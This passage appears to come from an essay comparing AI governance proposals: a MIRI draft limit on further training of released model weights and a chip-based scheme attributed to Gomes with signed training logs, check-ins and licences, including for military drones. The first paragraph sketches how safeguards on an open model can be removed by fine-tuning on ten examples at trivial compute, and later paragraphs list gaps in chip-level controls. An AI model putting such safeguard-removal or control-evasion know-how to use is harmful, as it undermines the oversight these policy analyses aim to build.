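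The MIRI draft assumes that weights already released will stay in circulation and is meant to limit how far people can modify them. It would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train older models further. That would prevent major upgrades but not the removal of safeguards. For example, training an open model with 70 billion parameters on ten examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, takes 6 × 70 billion × 25,000, or about 10¹⁶ operations by the usual formula, which is a ten-millionth of the limit.

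Gomes would instead build the safeguards into chips and offer wider export markets to manufacturers that included them. Each chip would keep a signed record of large training runs. The most powerful models would run only in registered installations, and a chip that failed to check in periodically would lose some of its abilities. Regional bodies, such as ones under the African Union, could verify compliance so that the system did not belong only to rich countries.

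This is a real alternative to choosing between a ban and free release, but it has some of the same gaps. A record of large training runs would miss the ten-example attack, as the MIRI limit does. Older chips without the safeguards would keep working for years. Gomes's version of openness is also narrower than today's for the strongest models, since people could download them but not run them wherever they liked.

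Gomes's system would be very hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A drone may have no radio link in combat, so the system would have to rely on a licence stored in the chip, which an authority would renew between missions. Few armies would buy a weapon that could slow down or stop because a foreign body had declined to renew its licence. Armies would look for older chips or build their own, and governments would probably demand a military exemption before they agreed to the rest of the proposal.
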